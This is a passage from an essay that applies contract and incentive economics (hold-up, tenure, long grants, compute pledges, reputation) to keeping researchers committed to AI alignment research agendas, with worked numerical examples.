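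One side may have to deposit money as a guarantee of good behaviour. If neither side can make a deposit, and other things are equal, authority should go to the side with the higher cost of investing or the weaker bargaining position. For a research agenda, that could mean letting a junior researcher propose the programme and the organisation accept or refuse it. But the contract allows other outcomes besides the efficient one, and the two sides may expect one of those instead.

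### Promotion rules

Employers already use something like an option when they promote people. In 1988 Charles Kahn and Gur Huberman analysed "up-or-out" rules, which require a firm to promote an employee at a set wage by a certain date or dismiss them. The firm gains nothing by pretending a skilled employee is unskilled, because it would lose that person. The rule is wasteful when someone falls just short of promotion. With a promotion bonus of 52.8, an organisation would dismiss a researcher with a depth of 8, even though the skill was still worth 48 more there than elsewhere.

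In *The Role of Promotion in Inducing Specific Human Capital Acquisition* (1993), Canice Prendergast proposed that a firm can encourage people to acquire firm-specific skills by attaching fixed wages to jobs and promoting those who have the skills, provided that the skills are worth much more to the firm in the senior job.

Suppose a unit of depth is worth 2 to the organisation in a junior post and 6 in a senior one, and the senior post pays 35.2 more. Promotion gains the organisation 4 per unit, so it promotes anyone whose depth reaches 8.8. A researcher who studies to that depth has a net gain of about 24.6, compared with 8 for stopping at a depth of 4. If depth were worth 5 in the junior post, promotion would gain the organisation only 1 per unit. It would then pay at most 8.8 extra to promote someone with a depth of 8.8, which is too little to make the study worthwhile. If the senior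 post paid more than that, the organisation would do better to keep the skilled researcher in the junior post at junior pay.

Fixed salary levels, like those at Anthropic, suit a promotion scheme because the organisation cannot easily promote someone without raising their pay. But senior research posts often involve managing people and raising money, which may use less agenda-specific skill than junior posts. Promotion would encourage researchers to deepen their agenda-specific skills only if the senior post gave them harder problems within the agenda. The scheme would also stop working if the organisation closed the agenda before anyone was due for promotion.

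### Rights over code, data and publication

An organisation can also strengthen a researcher's position by giving up control of something the researcher needs. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine to explain the ownership argument that Hart developed with Sanford Grossman. The contract between the plant and the mine fixes the price of coal but not its ash content, so the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is expensive to burn, and charge more for cleaner coal. A power company that expects this may build somewhere less convenient, halfway between several mines.

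If the power company buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal and has no reason to stay away. But the mine's manager, now an employee, needs the company's permission to try an idea for running the mine better, and the company can take part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for such ideas.

For a research agenda, the relevant assets include code, data, trained models and the right to publish. Suppose a contract lets a researcher take the agenda's code and data to another job, and this raises portability from 0.4 to 0.6. The researcher then chooses an investment of 7.6 and the joint optimum is 9.2, so the bargaining gap falls from 2.4 to 1.6.

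The right to take code reduces hold-up only if it applies to researchers who resign. If they may take the code only when the organisation closes the agenda, their outside option during ordinary bargaining is no better than before, so depth rises only to 6.8 and the bargaining gap is still 2.4.

Organisations would probably prefer the narrower right. Hart reports that venture capital investors often gain or lose control of a start-up according to verifiable measures such as its earnings. Similarly, an employer could keep exclusive rights to an agenda's code as long as it funded the agenda at a stated level. This would protect researchers if the agenda closed, but the employer could still bargain hard with them while it continued.

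Hart's work with John Moore implies that assets that are useful only together should have the same owner. If a contract lets departing researchers take interpretability software, they gain little if they can no longer use the private model it was built for. The contract could also give them limited access to the model, but the organisation may have good reasons to refuse, including security. The organisation may also spend less on software that its staff could take to a rival.

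A right to publish requires less of the organisation. A contract could give it 60 days to object to a paper on listed grounds, such as security or privacy, after which the researcher could publish. Published work improves the researcher's outside option. It also brings credit that the organisation cannot take back, so more of the skill's value goes directly to the researcher. That makes Hausch and Che's result less of an obstacle to other contract terms. However, publication does not compensate for spillovers and may increase them.

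### Could cleverer contracts remove the problem?

The theory behind these remedies assumes that contracts have gaps because nobody can describe the future well enough. It also assumes that people can foresee what they might gain or lose, since otherwise they would not worry about hold-up. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a tension between these assumptions. People who can foresee their possible gains and losses could write a contract about those, and fill in the physical details once they knew them, as long as they had a way to make each other tell the truth.

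Hart describes such a scheme, which also works for research. Suppose pay is meant to depend on how much effort a test takes, which both sides know but no court can measure. The researcher says the effort is worth 60. The organisation may accept this or challenge it by claiming that the true figure is 40. If it challenges, the researcher pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer of 50 to do the test.

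A researcher whose true figure is 40 gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the organisation receives the fine. A researcher whose true figure is 60 refuses, and the organisation pays a fine itself. The organisation therefore challenges only false claims, and the researcher has no reason to make one.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, under fairly general conditions, people who can commit not to renegotiate a contract lose nothing by being unable to describe future events in it. In the models economists typically use, this remains true even if they can renegotiate, as long as they are at least slightly averse to risk. *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin, 2002) adds that contracts may still fall short of the ideal for other reasons.

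Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which the gaps do matter. The model assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk, cannot involve a third party, and can always renegotiate. Hart later wrote that he was not very comfortable with such strong assumptions. His main reply now is that people do not seem to use schemes like Maskin and Tirole's. Eighteen years after their paper, he knew of nobody who had, and he concluded that people are not as rational as the theory assumes.

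Hart and Moore therefore developed a different account, in which a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. People who get less than they expected to be entitled to under the contract become resentful and cooperate less, which Hart calls "shading". People have more to resent under a scheme with many possible outcomes.

Hart (2011), in *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points*, applied this to investments that benefit the other side. If the buyer felt no resentment, letting the investor set the final price would encourage the right investment, because the investor would keep the whole gain. Suppose an investment costs 12 and has a 50% chance of raising the value of some work from 40 to 100. If the investor then charges 100, the buyer feels cheated of 60. If the investor loses 0.2 for each unit of resentment, the loss is 12. A contract that limits the price to between 40 and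 70 halves that loss and leaves the investment just worthwhile. A researcher's contract could similarly let the researcher choose a bonus or a share of computing within a narrow range.

This account explains why people avoid elaborate schemes, but it is less precise than the older theory because people can depart from full rationality in many ways. It also suggests that simple, fixed promises work better than Hausch and Che's theorem implies, because people who regard the original terms as fair may not try to renegotiate them.

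### Underinvestment without broken promises

Researchers may underinvest even if the organisation can commit fully to its contract terms. *Contracting for Information* (Wang, September 2026) models an organisation that commits to a menu of experiments and payments before a researcher invests in tools or training. The investment makes a low research cost more likely, but only the researcher learns the actual cost.

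A researcher with low costs could pretend they were high, so the organisation has to pay enough extra to prevent this. The prospect of that extra profit encourages the researcher to invest. If the investment is expensive, the organisation must offer a larger profit and may prefer a cheaper menu of contracts under which the researcher doesn't invest. In Wang's numerical example, the organisation stops encouraging investment once the investment costs more than about 93% of the most it could cost and still be worthwhile.

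Wang attributes the shortfall to the need to share profit with the researcher. It is not hold-up, because nobody breaks a promise or renegotiates in this model. A researcher who learns too little under a firm five-year promise may therefore not be worried about the promise. The result depends on the model having only two possible costs. With three, Wang found a case in which the organisation encourages too much investment. Wang also assumes that a contract can specify the experiment, so real organisations may find it even harder to get the investment they want.

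### Redrafting a compute pledge

Computing is one of the easier things to promise in a verifiable way, because computers can keep records of who used which chips and for how long. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was too vague to check. A company that wanted to make a similar promise enforceable could put something like this into each team member's contract:

> Each quarter for four years, the company will make available to the named research team at least 5 units of computing, as defined in the schedule, on chips no more than one generation older than the newest it uses for training. The team's head decides how to use the computing. The company may not interrupt the team's work to run other jobs. Each year the quarterly amount will rise by half the percentage growth in the company's total computing. An outside auditor with access to the usage records will tell the team every quarter how much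 the company made available. The company will make up any shortfall within the next quarter. It may end this commitment on six months' notice by paying each team member the sum in the schedule.

If the company started with 100 units a year, the team would get 20. A quarterly minimum would prevent the company from leaving almost everything until the last year. The limit on the age of chips would stop it from supplying only obsolete hardware, and naming the team would stop it from counting safety work on ordinary products toward the team's share.

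The yearly adjustment follows Hart's suggestion in *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* that contracts should adjust to some verifiable measure of conditions. Suppose a piece of work is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 20, neither has anyone else to trade with, and a quarrel would destroy a quarter of the gain. Neither side would force a renegotiation at any price between 50 and 70. If the work's value doubled to 200, that range would become 87.5 to 132.5, and a seller tied to a price of 60 would want to reopen the contract. If the price had also doubled, to 120, it would still be acceptable to both.

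A fixed amount of computing can become unacceptable in the same way. If the company's computing grew fivefold, 20 units a year would be a very small share, as with OpenAI's pledge. A constant 20% would give the team 100 units, which the company might badly want back. The adjustment in the draft would give the team 60 units, or 12%. The auditor would have to see the company's total but would not have to publish it.

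The draft lets the company leave because the agenda may fail. The exit payment serves as severance, so it should be close to what the researchers would lose. Edlin and Reichelstein point out that courts often refuse to enforce very high penalties, which is another reason to base the payment on an honest estimate of that loss.

If a company guaranteed a research team computing power, it could no longer threaten to withhold chips to get better terms on something else. It could still give others credit for the team's work or hold down the team's pay, so the guarantee would work best together with a right to publish.

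Someone must also be willing to enforce the contract. Edlin and Reichelstein note that a contract does not affect later bargaining if neither side would go to court over it. Few researchers would want to sue their employer while still working there. The company could give an independent trustee the right to sue on the team's behalf and pay the trustee's legal costs in advance.

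## Tenure, long grants and the cost of keeping an agenda

Universities and research funders have mostly relied on broad commitments rather than detailed contract terms. Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, and some funders support a scientist for many years even if the early projects fail. These commitments can make it safer to learn a difficult specialism, but they can also leave an organisation paying for work it would rather stop.

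### Why universities offer tenure

Even after a professor has earned tenure through a long probation, the university can dismiss them for adequate cause. How much tenure protects a professor therefore depends on what counts as adequate cause and who decides.

Siow (1998), in *Tenure and Other Unusual Personnel Practices in Academia*, links tenure to three problems: scholars have to specialise as knowledge expands, their research becomes obsolete, and the university knows less about their work than they do. A specialist whose subject goes out of date may have little else to offer, and a secure post reduces the risk of specialising. *Faculty Privilege* (Masten, 2024) explains Siow's argument that a university would not just pay scholars in advance to specialise, because they could take the money and leave. But obsolescence is also an argument against tenure, because tenure makes it hard to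 replace people whose specialism no longer matters.

Tenure may also be a form of insurance. In Ito and Kahn's *Why is there tenure?* (1986), an employer wants someone to make a risky investment in skill, and promising long employment is an efficient way to share the risk. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, note that this argument also applies to the civil service and some law and accounting firms. Like fixed severance pay, a promise of long employment does not reduce the bargaining gap.

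A third theory is that professors choose their own colleagues and, without tenure, might avoid hiring anyone good enough to replace them. Carmichael's *Incentives in Academics* (1988) concludes that tenure is necessary for a department to hire the best candidates. The theory is also consistent with universities closing whole departments in a budget crisis, since closing a whole department doesn't punish anyone for having hired well. Tenure that allows such closures would do little to reassure a researcher worried about the future of their agenda.

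Masten doubts that any of these theories explains why universities differ from other employers. Companies also need people to take risks and learn specialised skills, yet they rarely offer tenure. Ordinary hold-up does not fit well either, because most professors could teach the same courses and do the same research at many of the more than 2,000 four-year colleges in the United States. A university that treated them badly should therefore lose them.

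### Hold-up over a professor's time

Masten's own explanation is that professors have two kinds of work, and time taken from research has lasting effects. Skills fade without use, methods change, and a scholar who returns after a break may find it harder to learn new ones. The scholar is then worth less to every university, even if none of their skills were specific to their current one.

Suppose a dean asks a chemist to run a degree programme for two years. The work is worth $100,000 to the university, but the interruption to research will lower the chemist's pay by $4,000 a year for the next 20 years, or $80,000 in total. A payment of $90,000 would leave both sides better off. But if the university pays upfront, the chemist can neglect the programme or leave. If it promises higher pay later, the dean may have moved on by then, and nobody can establish what the chemist would have earned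 without the interruption.

An AI company could create the same problem by asking an interpretability researcher to spend a year testing products. The researcher would keep the same salary but return with outdated skills and a weaker publication record.

In Masten's account, tenure makes the university's promise more credible because it stops the university from getting out of the bargain by dismissing the professor. Tenure can do this only if someone other than the administration has a say in whether a professor has performed badly. The historian Walter Metzger found 68 dismissals of American professors with indefinite appointments between 1860 and 1914, 62 of them without a hearing. By 1970, faculty had at least joint authority over dismissals at 36% of the institutions that answered a survey, and over reappointments at 25%. By 2001, they had at least joint authority over appointments and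 tenure at just under 70%.

Institutions that gave faculty this authority also published more. Research universities may simply trust their professors more, so Masten estimated how much each institution would have published under the other arrangement. In the 1970 estimates, faculty authority raised publication rates at the institutions that had granted it and would have lowered them at the others. In 2001 the correlation remained, but Masten no longer found evidence that authority caused it. These estimates come from a preliminary draft and depend on a statistical model of how each institution chose whether to grant authority.

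Research organisations outside universities could copy this part of tenure without promising anyone permanent employment. For example, a panel of specialists could decide whether a researcher had earned a promised bonus. The specialists would be less reliable judges of whether to continue the agenda if their own work depended on it.

### When scientists should control their work

Tenure usually also protects a professor's freedom to choose what to study. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, treat this freedom as the defining feature of academic research. A university can commit to leaving scientists in control, perhaps because its administrators gain little from directing them. A company cannot make the same commitment, because a manager who promises freedom can later buy equipment that suits only one kind of experiment.

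In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, scientists may prefer the practical work that would move it forward or something else. A university lets them choose, while a company makes them do the practical work, so it has to pay them more to compensate for the chance that they will dislike it.

Let p be the chance that practical work succeeds at a given stage, and z the cost to a scientist of doing unwanted work. Control by the company is better when

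p × (value of success at that stage) > z.

The value of success is low at the start because many later stages could still fail. Suppose a project has four stages, the final product is worth 10, p is 0.5, z is 1, and scientists prefer the practical work half the time. Suppose also that scientists who choose their own work require no pay. The company has to pay 0.5, which is z times the one-in-two chance of unwanted work.

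| Stage | Value of success | Net value under company control | Net value under scientists' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| Second | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| First | 0.44 | −0.28 | 0.11 |

The value of success at each stage is the higher of the two net values at the next stage. The scientists should control the first two stages and the company the last two. Aghion and colleagues prove that, in their model, moving a project from a company back to a university is never best, even if the chance of success varies between stages.

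They give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages succeed. A $100,000 difference in a scientist's salary hardly matters near the end, but at the first stage, where success may be worth only $10 million, it can matter more than the risk that the scientist will work on something else. In another of their examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance of success if it spends three stages in a university. The chance falls to 4.4% if a company takes over after the first stage, because the company can afford fewer scientists.

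The theory depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom, and there is some evidence that they do. Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same newly qualified biologists and found that the offers with more freedom paid roughly 20 to 30% less. Aghion and colleagues suggest that scientists value freedom more than this, since the comparison leaves out people who would never consider a company job.

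By this reasoning, researchers working on a mathematical theory of agents should have more control over their work than people testing a model that is about to be released. But the theoretical model behind this reasoning doesn't include investment in skill. Control over their work protects researchers who want to stay with an agenda, but it also lets them abandon it, so an organisation that wants depth in one agenda cannot be sure of getting it by giving researchers more control.

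### What economists publish after tenure

If job insecurity keeps researchers from ambitious work, their best research might come after tenure. Brogaard and colleagues looked for this pattern among academics who had worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Their main sample is 980 people they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after.

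Publications in 51 leading journals peaked around the year of tenure. The annual number fell by about 30% over the next two years and by a further 15% over the following eight. "Home runs", papers among the 10% most cited of their year, fell by 30% and then by another 35% over the same periods. The chance that a paper was a home run dropped from 20% in the year of tenure to 15% ten years later, while papers in the bottom 10% became more common.

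Some of the early decline is expected, because universities tend to grant tenure just after a run of success. Age doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since output peaked around tenure whether people received it in their fifth year or their seventh. Extra administrative work probably accounts for some of the fall in total output, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of weakest papers rose, since busy people would presumably drop their weakest projects first.

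Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks after tenure. Highly cited papers became rarer, whereas good risky projects should produce more of them. Failures became more common, which on its own could also be explained by greater risk-taking. The study had no comparison group of similar economists without tenure, and citations don't measure how well anyone understands a subject.

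The timing suggests that tenure motivates researchers partly as a prize, since they have a stronger reason to learn and publish before the decision than after it. If an organisation offered permanent posts to alignment researchers, the gains in expertise might therefore come mostly from those still hoping for one. That would help an agenda only if the committee awarding the posts rewarded mastery of difficult methods and not just the number of papers.

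### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, knowing that he would probably lose the funding if it failed. The project succeeded, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

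*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that gives scientists more room to fail. The study describes a typical NIH grant as funding a defined project for three years. HHMI selects "people, not projects", usually for five years at a time, and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses the award receives two more years of reduced funding, so the laboratory doesn't have to close at once.

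HHMI's approach follows a theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the paper. In his theory, a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. The funder may even have to promise not to dismiss someone after a poor start, although dismissal would look sensible by then.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prizes for young scientists, who depended mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then measured how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, HHMI's support increased total publications by 39% and papers among the most cited 1% by about 97%. The groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so a three-year trial might have shown no effect.

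HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. This is harder to explain by talent alone, and fits the idea that they took more risks.

However, HHMI did not choose scientists at random. The blog Nintil argues that those it chose were already so far ahead that it seems hard to correct for the difference statistically. Before appointment, they averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners. Subtracting these from the career totals leaves about 12.5 and 4.2 papers afterwards. The ratio rose from 2.3 to 3.0, an increase of 30%, much smaller than the headline figure. A simpler before-and-after estimate in the study itself gives a rise of only about 19% in total publications.

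The reweighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. If HHMI's judges could recognise people who were about to do their best work, some of the later success would have happened anyway. HHMI scientists also had generous research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists who relied on the NIH. Nintil adds that fewer than 10% of the NIH's main research grants now last three years or less, so the contrast with HHMI is smaller than the study suggests.

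Even if the estimates are right, they may not show that long funding produces more depth. After appointment, HHMI scientists used newer scientific keywords, and their topics overlapped about 10% less with their earlier work than the prizewinners' did. They seem to have used their security to explore, whereas inventors protected by dismissal laws produced less novel work. The inventors were safe only while they stayed useful to one firm. HHMI scientists could use their support to pursue a new direction, so they had less reason to specialise in one agenda.

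About 16% of HHMI's scientists lost their funding at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost it at the second, when recent success mattered much more. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a public agency could easily copy the programme, which depends on detailed advice from leading scientists and supports a very small elite.

Short-term funding between grants may provide some of the benefit of stability at lower cost. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* quotes a prominent researcher who applied for ten NIH grants in one year, won none, and did almost nothing else. The next year, three resubmissions succeeded in a row. The article suggests that the NIH consider giving laboratories with a single grant up to six months of bridging money, which it would recover from the new grant if one is awarded. This would avoid much of the harm that funding gaps do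 to trainees, without obliging the NIH to renew a bad project.

### The value of being able to stop

A long commitment is expensive because an organisation learns about an agenda as the work goes on. Suppose it has finished the first year of a three-year agenda, and the two remaining years cost 1 each. They will yield 4 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The organisation now learns which outcome it will get.

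If it can stop, it pays for the two years only when they will succeed, and so expects

0.6 × (4 − 2) = 1.2.

If it has promised to continue, it pays in either case and expects

0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4.

The right to stop is therefore worth 0.8. A commitment may still be better if it leads researchers to learn more and so makes success more valuable. For that to happen, the yield in the good case has to rise by more than a third, from 4 to above 5.33.

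A shorter promise is easier to justify. Suppose the organisation promises only one more year if the agenda fails, similar to HHMI's reduced funding after a bad review. The remaining years are then worth 0.8, and the good yield has to rise by only a sixth.

The answer also depends on how reliable the first year's results are. In the original case they are always right. If they are instead wrong about a quarter of good agendas and a quarter of bad ones, an organisation that follows them will close some agendas that would have worked and keep some that won't.

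| First-year results | Value with the right to stop | Value with a two-year promise | Rise in good yield needed to justify the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Wrong a quarter of the time | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

Long commitments therefore suit agendas that are hard to judge early. A theoretical agenda may produce little in its first year whether or not it eventually succeeds. But a practical test can show fairly clearly within months whether a method such as the sparse autoencoder works, and promising to continue whatever the result would risk wasting researchers' time.

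Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and quickly end those that don't show promise. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed set of projects, when scientists who expect a funder to stop early may never propose projects that take a long time to show promise. This is the same argument as the one about depth, except that researchers respond by changing what they propose instead of by learning less.

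Organisations can also fund an agenda for too long without having promised to. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin analysed this problem in 1995, building on János Kornai's idea of a soft budget constraint, under which an enterprise expects a rescue whenever it runs out of money. Suppose an agenda needs 1 unit of funding in each of two years and will produce results worth 1.5 units at the end. It isn't worth starting, because it costs 2 units in total. But once the first unit is spent, the funder can get 1.5 units by spending 1 more, so it continues. Researchers who foresee this have little reason to hold back a weak proposal.

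The funder would do better if it could commit to stopping projects that fail. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that dividing finance among several lenders can help, because each lender then has less reason to rescue a failing project. Dividing finance can also discourage good projects that are slow to produce returns. The same trade-off applies to an alignment agenda, since a single wealthy funder can protect it through a bad year but may also keep it going after it should have ended.

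### Committing to a person or to an agenda

An organisation could promise to keep employing a researcher without promising to continue the agenda. In the three-year example, suppose that 0.3 of the yearly cost of 1 is the researcher's salary and the rest pays for computing and assistants. If the agenda fails, the organisation stops paying for the computing and assistants and moves the researcher to other work worth 0.2 a year, so it loses only 0.1 a year on the salary. The two years are then worth 1.12, compared with 0.4 under a promise to continue the whole agenda.

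Guaranteeing only a researcher's salary is cheaper than guaranteeing the agenda, but it does less to encourage agenda-specific skill. In the earlier model of depth, the researcher chose a depth of 6.4 when the agenda had an 80% chance of continuing. Guaranteeing the agenda raises this to 7. Guaranteeing only the salary, like paying fixed severance, leaves it at 6.4 unless the researcher dislikes risk.

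The new job gives the researcher more reason to develop the old skill if it uses some of that skill. Suppose each unit of depth is worth 6 in the new job and 4 at other employers. The researcher and the organisation split the difference, so the researcher gets 5 per unit after the agenda ends instead of 4, and chooses a depth of 6.6. A large laboratory with several related agendas can offer such a job more easily than a charity with only one.

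A commitment to a researcher is stronger when it includes research money they control as well as a salary. An HHMI scientist can continue an agenda that everyone else has abandoned, but a tenured professor may not be able to. Nintil points out that American tenure typically pays nine months' salary a year and doesn't cover equipment or assistants, so professors still need grants.

How well tenure protects a research agenda depends on what the research requires. A tenured mathematician could go on developing infra-Bayesianism with little more than time, so tenure could protect a small theoretical agenda quite well. A tenured specialist in the inner workings of large models would also need computing power and access to the models, so an experimental agenda would need a separate promise of resources.

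Most funding falls between supporting a project and supporting a person. Nintil notes that NIH scientists usually spend some of a project's money on other ideas, and that HHMI considers what its candidates plan to study. A funder of alignment research could choose a person for five years, guarantee computing for their agenda for the first two, and then let them decide whether to continue with it. The guarantee would give the researcher more reason to learn the agenda's skills early, and the later freedom would limit the harm if the agenda turned out to be a poor choice.

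### Reputation instead of a promise

Even without a formal commitment, an organisation might keep its word if breaking it would put off future recruits. Whether this is enough depends on how many people it expects to hire and what it would gain by breaking its word.

In the worked example, suppose that the organisation can continue eight in ten agendas at no loss to itself, and that one in ten should end. The remaining one is worth continuing for the organisation and the researcher taken together, but it uses computing that would be worth 25 elsewhere. Researchers who trust the organisation to continue in that case choose a depth of 6.7, and those who don't choose 6.4. The organisation would get 20.1 by continuing and 25 by using the computing elsewhere, so it gains 4.9 by breaking its word.

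Suppose no later recruit then trusts the organisation. If salaries are fixed, it loses only about 0.23 on each recruit, so it would have to expect at least 22 more for honesty to be worthwhile. If people accept lower salaries from an employer they trust, it loses about 2.2 on each, and three recruits are enough. If the computing were worth 40 elsewhere, it would need 29 recruits even when trust lowers salaries.

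Reputation therefore does least to deter broken promises where a few researchers use very valuable computers. It is also a weak deterrent when managers change often, because a new manager benefits from breaking an old promise and may leave before recruitment suffers. A charity close to the end of its funding has even less reason to worry about future recruits.

Outsiders must also be able to tell a broken promise from a justified change of plan. OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team could be read in several ways, so it was hard to say how far the company had fallen short. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published the experiments that led it to lower the priority of sparse autoencoders. Researchers could check whether the method had disappointed, and had less reason to suspect that the company would drop a promising agenda in future. An organisation that wants to be free to cancel an agenda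 can protect its reputation by saying in advance what results would make it stop, and publishing those results if it does.
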